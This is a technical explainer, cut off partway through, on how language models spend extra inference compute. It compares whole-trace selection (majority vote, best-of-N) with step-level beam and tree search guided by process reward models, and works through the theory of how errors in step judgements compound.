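# Judging single reasoning steps versus selecting whole reasoning traces in language models

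## Steps, traces and the two ways of choosing between them

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Models tend to do better on multi-step problems when they write out their working before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A developer can then improve accuracy without retraining the model by using more computation on each problem. This is usually called test-time scaling, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search through partly written solutions.

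There are two main ways to use the computation. One is to have the model write many complete solutions and then choose among them. The other is to judge each solution while the model is still writing it, drop the weak beginnings and continue the strong ones. Judging along the way often gives worse answers, even though it can catch a mistake before the model builds on it.

### Traces, steps and prefixes

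*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates chain of thought with a car park with 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. The model writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5 before it gives the answer, rather than replying with just "5". In general, the model takes a problem $x$ and writes steps $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and then an answer $y$, drawing each step from a distribution that depends on $x$ and the earlier steps. The full sequence is a reasoning trace. The problem plus the steps written so far, $[x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$, is a prefix.

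Researchers have to decide where each step ends, because the text itself does not determine it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to put each step on a new line, while *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split traces at blank lines. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) varied the unit by task, from a couple of words in a crossword to a paragraph in a writing plan. It suggests that a step should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and big enough for someone to judge its prospects. A "step score" may therefore cover five words in one study and a whole paragraph in another.

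Choosing among traces requires traces that differ. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it produces essentially the same trace every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, sampling is the same as greedy decoding, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7.

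### Five procedures

Majority vote, which Wang and colleagues introduced as self-consistency, is the simplest.

1. Sample $N$ complete traces.
2. Read off the final answer of each and ignore the working.
3. Return the most common answer.

Choosing the most common answer among sampled traces assumes that correct traces reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while wrong traces reach various answers. With 40 traces per problem from Google's PaLM-540B model, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. It requires answers that can be matched against each other, and it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

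Best-of-N replaces the vote with a verifier, which is anything that scores text for quality. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to do this scoring.

1. Sample $N$ complete traces.
2. Score each one with the verifier.
3. Return the trace with the highest score.

Selecting the highest-scoring trace can recover a correct answer that appears only once, but a single wrong trace with an inflated score is enough to produce a wrong answer.

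Step-level beam search brings the verifier in earlier.

1. Sample several first steps and keep the $k$ best.
2. For each of the $k$ surviving prefixes, sample $n$ possible next steps, which gives $nk$ longer prefixes.
3. Score them all, keep the top $k$ and delete the rest.
4. Repeat from 2 until the traces are complete, then return the best.

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, choose the $k$ candidates to keep at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the top $k$.

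Tree search with backtracking allows a retreat. The depth-first version in *Tree of Thoughts* runs roughly as follows.

1. From the current prefix, generate several next steps and score each resulting prefix.
2. Move to the most promising one whose score clears a threshold.
3. If none clears it, go back to the parent prefix and try the next candidate there.
4. Record any complete trace, and go back for others while the budget lasts.

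More elaborate search methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, simulate continuations and pass the results back up the tree, so the search can return to a branch it had explored little.

Self-refinement works on whole drafts. In *Self-Refine* (2023) one model does everything, with three prompts and no extra training.

1. Write a complete solution.
2. Criticise it.
3. Revise it in the light of the criticism.
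4. Repeat 2 and 3 until some stopping condition holds.

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a fixed number of rounds and output that has stopped improving as typical stopping conditions.

The procedures differ most in when a judgement enters and what happens if it is wrong.

| Procedure | What the judgement concerns | When | Can the procedure undo a bad one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
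| Majority vote | Agreement between final answers | Once, at the end | No, but all the traces survive for another rule to re-examine |
| Best-of-N | Complete traces | Once, at the end | No, but again all the traces survive |
| Step-level beam search | Prefixes | After every step | No: deleted prefixes never return |
| Tree search with backtracking | Prefixes | After every step | A wrong acceptance, yes; a wrong rejection, only if the method revisits rejected branches |
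| Self-refinement | A complete draft | After every draft | Yes, if a later criticism catches it |

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, make the same distinction between search methods and class greedy and beam search as irreversible. The worst case in irreversible search is a pruning error that deletes every viable prefix, meaning every prefix from which the correct answer could still be reached. Later judgements, however good, cannot then recover the correct answer. A twenty-step beam search runs this risk at every step. Backtracking removes only part of the risk, because the depth-first version never returns to a branch that has fallen below the threshold.

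### Who judges, and how step scores become one score

The cheapest judge is the same model under a different prompt, which is self-evaluation. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a prefix was "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to lead to a solution, and sampled that verdict three times. One can also skip the words and read the model's token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then estimate "P(True)", the probability that the answer was correct, with encouraging calibration across a range of tasks. Xie and colleagues apply the same trick to every step. They pose its correctness as a multiple-choice question, take the probability of option A as a confidence $C(s^t)$, and rank prefixes by

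$$\prod_t P(s^t \mid x, s^{1:t-1})^{\lambda}\, C(s^t)^{1-\lambda},$$

where $P$ is the probability with which the model wrote the step and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Trained verifiers come in two kinds. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete trace. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on sampled solutions that a program had marked right or wrong by the final answer alone. This labeling is cheap, but it gives full credit to a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. To train their PRM, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

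Exact checkers, such as the proof checker Lean or unit tests for code, give a definite result rather than an estimate, but they exist only for some tasks. Unit tests also need a program that runs, so they suit finished work better than prefixes.

Using a PRM for best-of-N requires combining each trace's step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if one treats the scores as independent. They also tried taking the minimum, which rates a trace by its weakest step. The two methods can rank traces differently. For example, four steps at 0.90 have a product of 0.66 and twelve steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.54, so the short trace ranks higher by product and the long one by minimum. The choice made little difference in their tests, where selecting by product solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by minimum solved 77.6%.

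A third option is to use only the last step's score. Zhang and colleagues found that this works better than the product or the minimum for PRMs whose training labels estimate future success, for instance by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many end correctly. Each of these scores predicts whether the final answer will be right, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and the last score already takes the whole trace into account. The product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements of correctness.

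### Two meanings of "a good step"

That difference in scoring comes from an ambiguity about whether the score measures a step's correctness or the chance of success after it.

The Game of 24, one of the tasks in *Tree of Thoughts*, shows that a step can be correct and still leave no way to reach the answer from there. The player must combine four numbers, each used once, with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and a model begins with 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13. The sum is correct, but no combination of those three numbers makes 24, so the model can't solve the problem unless it goes back and chooses a different first step.

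Suppose another trace begins with 10 − 4 = 5, which is wrong. It then computes 13 − 9 = 4 and 5 × 4 = 20, rechecks the first subtraction, corrects it to 6, and finishes with 6 × 4 = 24. A judge that checks each step for correctness would accept the first trace's opening step and reject this one's. A beam search that keeps only one prefix would then discard the trace that was going to succeed.

The chance of success has a precise definition. For a prefix $p$ of problem $x$, let the model write continuations $c$ at random. The recoverability of $p$ is

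$$q(x,p) = \Pr[\text{the answer of } p \text{ followed by } c \text{ is correct}].$$

The value of $q$ depends on both the prefix and the model, since a model that rechecks its work can recover from an error that another model could not. A verifier that estimates $q$ is a value model. Zhang and colleagues use "PRM" only for verifiers that judge whether the current step is correct, but much of the literature uses the term for both kinds, which has caused confusion.

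*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) measures a prefix's gain, $q(x,p) - q(x,\emptyset)$, where $\emptyset$ is the empty prefix. A prefix with $q = 0.9$ has contributed nothing if the model solves the problem from scratch 90% of the time. The subtraction doesn't change how prefixes rank for one problem and one model, but it matters when pooling data across problems or models of different ability.

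Human labellers also encountered steps that were correct but did little to advance the solution. In the first phase of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, labellers rated several alternative next steps at a time. The solution then continued from a positive step chosen at random, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable and correct but made "frustratingly slow progress".

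### Coverage and the answer returned

Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ sampled traces is correct. Selected accuracy is the share for which the selection procedure returns a correct answer, and it equals coverage only if the verifier is perfect.

The standard estimate of coverage draws $N$ traces for a problem, counts the $C$ correct ones, and works out the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains at least one:

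$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

averaged over problems. With 10 traces, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, this comes to 0.53, while a trace picked blindly is right only 20% of the time.

In practice the gap can be large. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 traces per problem from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the accuracy of the answer selected by majority vote or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

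Some of that coverage is probably luck, since a trace counts as correct if its final answer matches, even if the reasoning is wrong. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, reaches 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts, and it is unlikely to have reasoned its way to all of those answers. Coverage is more reliable on code, where unit tests pick out the working solutions. When Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues, the share solved rose from 15.9% to 56%.

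Many disputes about test-time methods come from confusing these two quantities. A claim that repeated sampling "solves" 98% of problems assumes a perfect verifier, so comparing that figure with the accuracy of a beam search that had to pick its own answer puts the beam search at an unfair disadvantage. Step-level search affects both quantities, because its judgements determine which traces are finished and which one is returned, whereas best-of-N only selects from the traces the model sampled.

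### The puzzle

If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, a twenty-step trace has only a 36% chance of being free of errors, so checking steps to catch errors early should help. A step score also shows where a mistake is, which a single score for the whole trace cannot. The same amount of computation should also be more effective if none of it is used to continue a prefix that will lead to a wrong answer.

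Zhou and colleagues ran beam search on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate solutions and a conventional PRM to judge them. The share of problems solved fell from 43.2% with a budget of 4 initial samples to 23.0% with 100. When they instead used a verifier they had trained to predict gain, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 73.6% over the same budgets, so the search itself did not cause the drop.

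They interpret this as evidence that step correctness is a poor target. That may be right, but the conventional PRM's scores did not measure correctness alone, because it was trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset whose step labels come from sampled continuations. The drop still needs explaining, since the search had more candidates to choose from and a score for every prefix, yet reached little more than half the accuracy.

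## Theory of how errors in step judgements add up during a search

Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its traces. The probability that at least one of eight traces is correct is then $1-0.7^8$, or about 94%. If a selector picks a correct trace in 80% of those cases, whole-trace selection succeeds about 75% of the time.

Suppose a step-level search on the same problem prunes 20 times and keeps a viable prefix with probability 95% each time. It reaches the correct answer with probability $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. The step judgements go wrong only a quarter as often as the selector does, but all 20 must be correct. To match 75%, the search would have to keep a viable prefix with probability about 98.6% at each pruning.

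A rate of 95% per stage is also only slightly better than random selection. A search that kept one continuation at random after each step would be sampling an ordinary trace, which succeeds 30% of the time, equivalent to a rate of 94.2% per stage.

| Pruning stages | Success at 95% per stage | Per-stage rate of a random choice | Per-stage rate needed to reach 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
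| 10 | 60% | 88.7% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 36% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| 50 | 8% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

With 50 stages, a verifier that keeps a viable prefix 95% of the time does worse than choosing at random.

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, prove the general version. If a verifier wrongly rejects a viable prefix with probability $\alpha$ at each of $M$ points along a solution path, the path survives with probability $(1-\alpha)^M$. For the path to survive with probability $q$, the error rate can be at most

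$$1-q^{1/M} \approx \frac{\log(1/q)}{M}.$$

Doubling the number of stages therefore roughly halves the error rate that the search can tolerate.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every stage, that a viable candidate is always available, and that the search never backtracks.

Phua and colleagues define each error rate as conditional on the path having survived so far, so the product of the per-stage success rates is exact even when errors at different stages are related. For a given average rate, variation between stages slightly lowers the chance that a search succeeds. For example, ten stages at 90% and ten at 100% give 35%, compared with 36% for twenty stages at 95%. Variation between problems raises the overall success rate. If the verifier never errs on half of the problems and keeps a viable prefix 90% of the time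 per stage on the other half, a twenty-stage search solves 56% of them overall. Average step accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well a search will do.

Whether the sampled continuations include a viable one depends on how the difficulty is spread across steps. If all 20 steps are equally hard for the model in the example, each continuation stays viable about 94% of the time, and four samples almost always include a viable one. If all the difficulty lies in one step, which the model gets right 30% of the time, four continuations all miss it with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%, and the verifier then has no viable continuation to choose. Eight whole traces all miss that step only 6% of the time.

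A search can tolerate more errors in step judgements if it can backtrack and reach the answer by other routes. Phua and colleagues measured this on 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. They made an exact dead-end checker wrongly reject viable states at a chosen rate. A solution path had about 20 branch points, so at a 5% error rate a single path would avoid rejection 36% of the time. The solver, which could backtrack and find other solutions, still solved 96% of the problems. It solved 56% at an error rate of 20%, and 17% at 30%.

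The solver still solved every problem when the checker made the opposite mistake and missed half of the dead ends, because it only took longer to back out of them. A step-level beam search can't back out, and each dead end it keeps takes a place in the beam that a viable prefix could have had.

The calculation also treats a prefix as either viable or lost. In practice, many prefixes still have some chance of leading to a correct answer, so discarding the best one lowers the chance of success only by the difference between its chance and that of the prefix kept. The 36% figure applies to problems with real dead ends, not to mathematics in general.

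### Selecting for lucky scores

So far we have assumed the 95% figure. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) look at where errors in step judgements come from and argue that a search makes more of them as it considers more candidates.

In their model, a search scores $n$ candidates at one stage. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus noise:

$$R_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

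One candidate is correct, and its quality exceeds that of each of the other $n-1$ by a gap $\Delta$. The noise is independent across candidates and has the same spread for each.

A normally distributed draw exceeds $x$ standard deviations with probability of roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$. Among $m$ draws, about $m e^{-x^2/2}$ will exceed that level, and this number falls to one at $x=\sqrt{2\log m}$. The luckiest of the $n-1$ wrong candidates therefore gains about

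$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

over its true quality. The correct candidate is a single draw, so on average it gains nothing. Its expected score stays ahead of the best wrong one as long as $\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Solving for $n$ gives the largest useful pool,

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In their set-up, a beam of width $k$ extends each of its $k$ prefixes in $k$ ways. It therefore compares $k^2$ candidates, so the largest useful width is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down.

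| Gap divided by noise, $\Delta/\sigma$ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit grows so quickly with $\Delta/\sigma$ that a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

This limit is also conservative. Beam search keeps the top $k$ candidates, so it loses the correct one only if at least $k$ wrong ones outscore it, and real pools often contain several correct candidates. The square-root formula also overstates the bonus in small pools. For 15 wrong candidates it gives $2.33\sigma$, while the paper's fuller expression gives about $1.77\sigma$. With $\Delta/\sigma=2.33$ and 16 candidates, exactly at the limit, the correct candidate still gets the top score about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

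Dalal and colleagues expect search beyond the limit to reduce accuracy, but i.i.d. noise of this kind has that effect only if every extra candidate is wrong. If a fixed share of candidates is correct, however many the search samples, and all of them have equal noise, then a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so accuracy at that stage rises with the size of the pool. When accuracy instead falls as a search widens, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' beam search, something other than independent noise is probably involved.

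Best-of-N also picks the candidate with the highest noisy score, so it can choose one whose score is too high by chance. Dalal and colleagues treat it as a beam search of depth one. This risk arises once in best-of-N, but 20 times in a 20-stage search, which also discards most of the candidates at each stage.

### A test with two kinds of score

Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generated the steps. The search was run with two kinds of score and was otherwise unchanged. The first was perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so the search favoured the most predictable traces. The second came from a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at each beam width, where width 1 means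 a single sample with no selection.

| Score and model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity, Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| PRM, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

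The results support the claim that whether a wider search helps depends on the quality of the score. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because the experiments did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, and the useful widths were inferred from the accuracies. The declines under perplexity are also uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

The PRM runs did not reach a turning point either. A beam of width 4 took about a week on one A100 GPU for each subject and random seed, so the test went no wider. It also did not include best-of-N with the same PRM. The test therefore shows that a PRM can make step-level search better than a single sample, but leaves open whether the same computation would have helped more if used to select among whole traces.

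Perplexity-guided search lowered Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology from 63.0% to 59.7%. The top two scores were often close, within 0.1 of each other in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case the search dropped the path to the right answer because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher.

Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that the single sample got right and the width-4 search got wrong. The wrong trace consistently had the better score. But I would expect this even from a harmless search, since any search that selects for score will return high-scoring traces.

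### Scores that favour the wrong prefixes

Bias is a systematic tendency to overrate some prefixes, and unlike noise, it does not average out over more samples. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search that ranks prefixes by the model's own probability and uses a reward model only on complete traces. The paper's guarantees require the correct prefix to be more probable than every rival of the same length. He, Cheng and colleagues also construct a case that violates this condition, in which a search that keeps one prefix discards the best trace with probability at least 3/4, however many samples it draws.

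Even with the condition, the search can fail if it takes too few samples. It estimates each token's probability by sampling continuations and counting. When there are very many rare wrong tokens, a few are sampled by chance, look more probable than they are and fill the beam. He and colleagues show that when the model writes the correct token 2% of the time, there are cases where a search with up to 156 samples per prefix loses the best trace at least half the time. Their construction needs far more than six million possible tokens, which no ordinary model has, so it is more realistic if each "token" is read as a whole written step. Both results prove that such cases exist but don't show how common they are.

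*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a correct step might be improbable. It models reasoning as a tree with common and rare transitions. For example, a language model can decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the digits from left to right or by doing the arithmetic. Comparing digits is the common route, but only arithmetic settles whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. In the paper's model, verifiers give higher scores to routes that are correct more often, so they undervalue the rare route even on problems that only the rare route can solve.

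This bias affects ORMs as well as PRMs, so it can't by itself explain why step-level search does worse. Step-level search also discards the rare route at the fork, while whole-trace sampling still completes it. Bu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply directly to large models.

Overconfidence is a related problem. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports it in two PRMs on MATH500, especially the weaker one. Particle filtering copies prefixes at random in proportion to their scores, so exaggerated differences between early scores can make it commit to a few prefixes too soon. Beam search ranks prefixes instead, so adding the same amount to every score would not change which ones it keeps.

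### Dead ends that outrank every viable prefix

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, put noise and bias into one model. At stage $t$, the verifier gives a prefix $p$ the score

$$\hat V(p) = V(p)+\beta_t(p)+\varepsilon_t(p),$$

where $V$ is the true value, $\beta_t$ is a bias of limited size and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$.

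They start with a search that keeps only the top-scoring prefix. It fails at a stage if some non-viable prefix outscores all the viable ones. To bound the chance of this, they pick a cutoff and ask how often every viable prefix falls below it while at least one non-viable prefix lands above it. With $N_v$ viable and $N_w$ non-viable candidates, the probability of failure is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N_v}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N_w}\right].$$

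Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Gamma$ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before noise, and $\lambda$ sets the cutoff. The bound holds for every $\lambda$, so one can choose the value that makes the bound largest.

With $\Gamma = 2.33\sigma_t$, one viable prefix and 15 non-viable ones, the search fails at least 13% of the time. With four viable and 12 non-viable prefixes, this lower bound drops below 1%. A weak generator therefore harms the search in two ways, by supplying fewer viable prefixes and more non-viable ones that might score highly by chance.

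A further theorem accounts for the chance that none of the $N$ sampled continuations is viable, which is $(1-p)^N$ if each is viable with probability $p$. Sampling more continuations reduces this risk but also adds more non-viable alternatives. The chance of surviving the whole search is at most the expected product of the survival bounds for each stage, so errors compound as in the opening calculation.

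### Why early judgements are the weakest

Joo and Klabjan assume that the limits on bias and noise shrink as a trace gets longer, because early steps are further from the answer. The risk at each stage may then fall with depth, but the total risk still grows because every stage adds some.

Measurements partly support this. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports that the correlation between a Qwen PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a trace and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of that difference would remain even with a perfect verifier, because the outcome is still open early in a trace.

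*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple model of the same effect. If a final score is the sum of $L$ independent token scores, its correlation with the score after $\tau$ tokens is $\sqrt{\tau/L}$. The correlation is 0.22 after the first of 20 equal steps and 0.71 halfway through, so a beam search has to make its first irreversible choices when the partial scores are least predictive of the final score.

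They nevertheless reach an optimistic conclusion. Under their assumptions, the chance of discarding the best of $N$ candidates is at most

$$(N-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the expected gap in partial score between the best candidate and its closest rival. This becomes tiny when the gap is large compared with the noise. But with 16 candidates, $\Delta/\sigma$ has to be about 5.3 before the bound guarantees the 1.4% error rate that the opening example allows. At a ratio of 3 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. "Best" here also means the candidate that the PRM itself will score highest once the step is complete. The guarantee is about early scores agreeing with later ones, and both could favour a wrong step.

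### Wider beams and a more cautious selection rule

Keeping more prefixes helps, because a beam of width $w$ loses every viable prefix only if at least $w$ non-viable ones outscore them all. In the earlier example of one viable prefix among 16 candidates, with a gap of $2.33\sigma$, keeping four prefixes instead of one raises the viable prefix's chance of surviving the stage from about 70% to 94%. The chance of a viable prefix surviving twenty such stages would still be only about 27%, although a real search would often have several viable candidates after the first few stages.

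This benefit depends on independent errors. If a PRM overrates one line of reasoning, it will probably overrate all the near-copies of it too, and they can fill a wide beam together. Joo and Klabjan therefore propose a rule, which they call maximin search, that penalises similar prefixes. It keeps the set $S$ of $m$ prefixes that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a prefix's score, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes on a scale from 0 to 1, and $B$ reflects how far the scores might be wrong. They compute similarity from the PRM's internal representations and estimate $B$ from how much the step scores vary within a trace. If similar prefixes have similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could contain.

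Suppose two near-identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.89, an unrelated one scores 0.80, and $B$ is 0.3. The two similar prefixes have a combined score of 1.79 and a penalty of 0.60, which leaves 1.19. Replacing the second with the unrelated prefix lowers the combined score to 1.70 and the penalty to 0.42, which leaves 1.28. The rule therefore selects the pair with the slightly lower combined score, which keeps a different approach in the search.

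Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They used four mathematics benchmarks and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel traces. Maximin search came first or tied for first in 14 of 16 comparisons. On MATH500 with Qwen and a budget of 16, ordinary PRM-guided beam search solved 72.4% of problems, best-of-N 75.2% and maximin search 76.8%. With Phi and a budget of 64, they solved 66.4%, 65.8% and 70.2% respectively.

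The paper reports average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, but most of that improvement comes from two sets of AIME competition problems, with 30 problems each. On the 2024 set, Qwen's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7% with a budget of 16. That is an 88% relative gain, but it means solving five problems instead of fewer than three, and best-of-N also solved five. On MATH500, the relative gains were between 1% and 6%.

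They also added artificial noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1.0, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3.0, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so noise of 3.0 should make the choice of prefixes close to random. Random pruning amounts to ordinary sampling, and this generator already solves 70.4% of MATH500 with greedy decoding, which would explain why accuracy fell so little.

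## Theory of when step-level guidance pays

Errors also compound in whole-trace sampling. A trace is less likely to be correct when it has more steps that could go wrong, so on a long problem the model may never write a correct trace for a selector to find. Accurate step judgements can mostly solve this problem.

### What exact step values save

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy task to show how large the saving can be. A model writes a string by choosing each letter at random from a, b and c, and the string passes if it contains no c. Each letter has a 2/3 chance of not being c, so a 50-letter string passes with probability $(2/3)^{50}$, or about once in 640 million draws.

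The value of a prefix, or its recoverability, is the chance that a random completion of it passes. This is $(2/3)^{50-h}$ after $h$ letters without a c, and zero once a c appears. A sampler with access to these values can build the string letter by letter, accepting each draw with a probability proportional to the value of the resulting prefix. Here it keeps every a and b and redraws every c, which takes an average of 1.5 draws per position, or 75 for the whole string.

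Rohatgi and colleagues express the saving with two coverage coefficients, which are different from pass@N. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over traces and $\pi^*$ the same distribution restricted to correct traces. The coefficients are

$$C_{\text{seq}}=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)},\qquad C_{\text{act}}=\max_{h,\,y}\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The compute needed to draw whole traces until one passes grows with $C_{\text{seq}}$, which is $1.5^{50}$ in the toy task. With exact values, the compute needed to sample step by step grows with $C_{\text{act}}$ times the trace length, and $C_{\text{act}}$ is only 1.5.

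Exact values would also make a very simple search reliable when answers are either right or wrong. The value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations, so at least one continuation is as good as the prefix. A search that takes the best of all the continuations at each step therefore never lowers its chance of success. If that chance starts above zero, the complete trace also has a value above zero, so it must be correct.

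This argument fails if answers can earn partial credit. In an example adapted from the paper, a string of 20 random bits earns 1 if it starts with 0 and its last ten bits are all 0, 1/512 if it starts with 1, and nothing otherwise. Strings that start with 0 earn only 1/1024 on average, so a beam search of any width up to 512 drops every prefix that starts with 0 and ends up with 1/512. A sampler that draws strings in proportion to their probability times their reward earns about 1/3 on average.

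However, computing exact values is usually intractable, so developers train a network to predict them from sampled completions. These predictions contain errors.

### What a slightly wrong value function does

Suppose a verifier for the letter task overrates every prefix that ends in "a" by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ and is otherwise exact. The step-by-step sampler then writes "a" with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1/2. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability is 52.4%.

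Over $H$ letters, the expected number of a's rises by about $\varepsilon H/4$, while the standard deviation of the count is only about $\sqrt H/2$. The bias is therefore easier to detect in longer strings, and the distribution of outputs shifts by an amount of order $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. Total variation distance measures this shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 0.13 at 50 letters and 0.9 at 5,000.

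All of these strings pass, because the verifier still gives zero to any prefix that contains a c. The error distorts the distribution of outputs but doesn't make any of them incorrect. The distortion matters if you want a varied set of test cases, but not if you want one correct answer to a maths problem.

A score that arrives one step late can do more harm. In another example from the paper, the model writes random bits, while 73% of the bits in the target distribution are 1. The verifier gives each prefix the value that was correct one bit earlier. Its scores are always within a factor of two of the correct values, but they are the same for both possible next bits, so they give the sampler no guidance and only 50% of the bits it writes are 1.

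Delays like this could easily arise in practice, since a mistake is often easier to recognise once its consequences appear. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a task to produce one. The model writes blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block is 1 if the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s. A string passes if every block ends in 0. The next-to-last bit settles whether a block will pass, but a network can detect this only by computing whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which is hard to learn by gradient descent. Once the last bit appears, the network only has to check that bit. If the scores are uninformative until then, a sampler that cannot backtrack produces ten passing blocks about once in 1,024 attempts.

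### A walk that can step back

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), an algorithm that takes a random walk on the tree of all possible prefixes.

1. Start from the empty prefix.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the model's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the longer prefix.
3. Give the move back to the previous prefix a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current one.
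4. With probability 1/2, stay put. Otherwise, choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.
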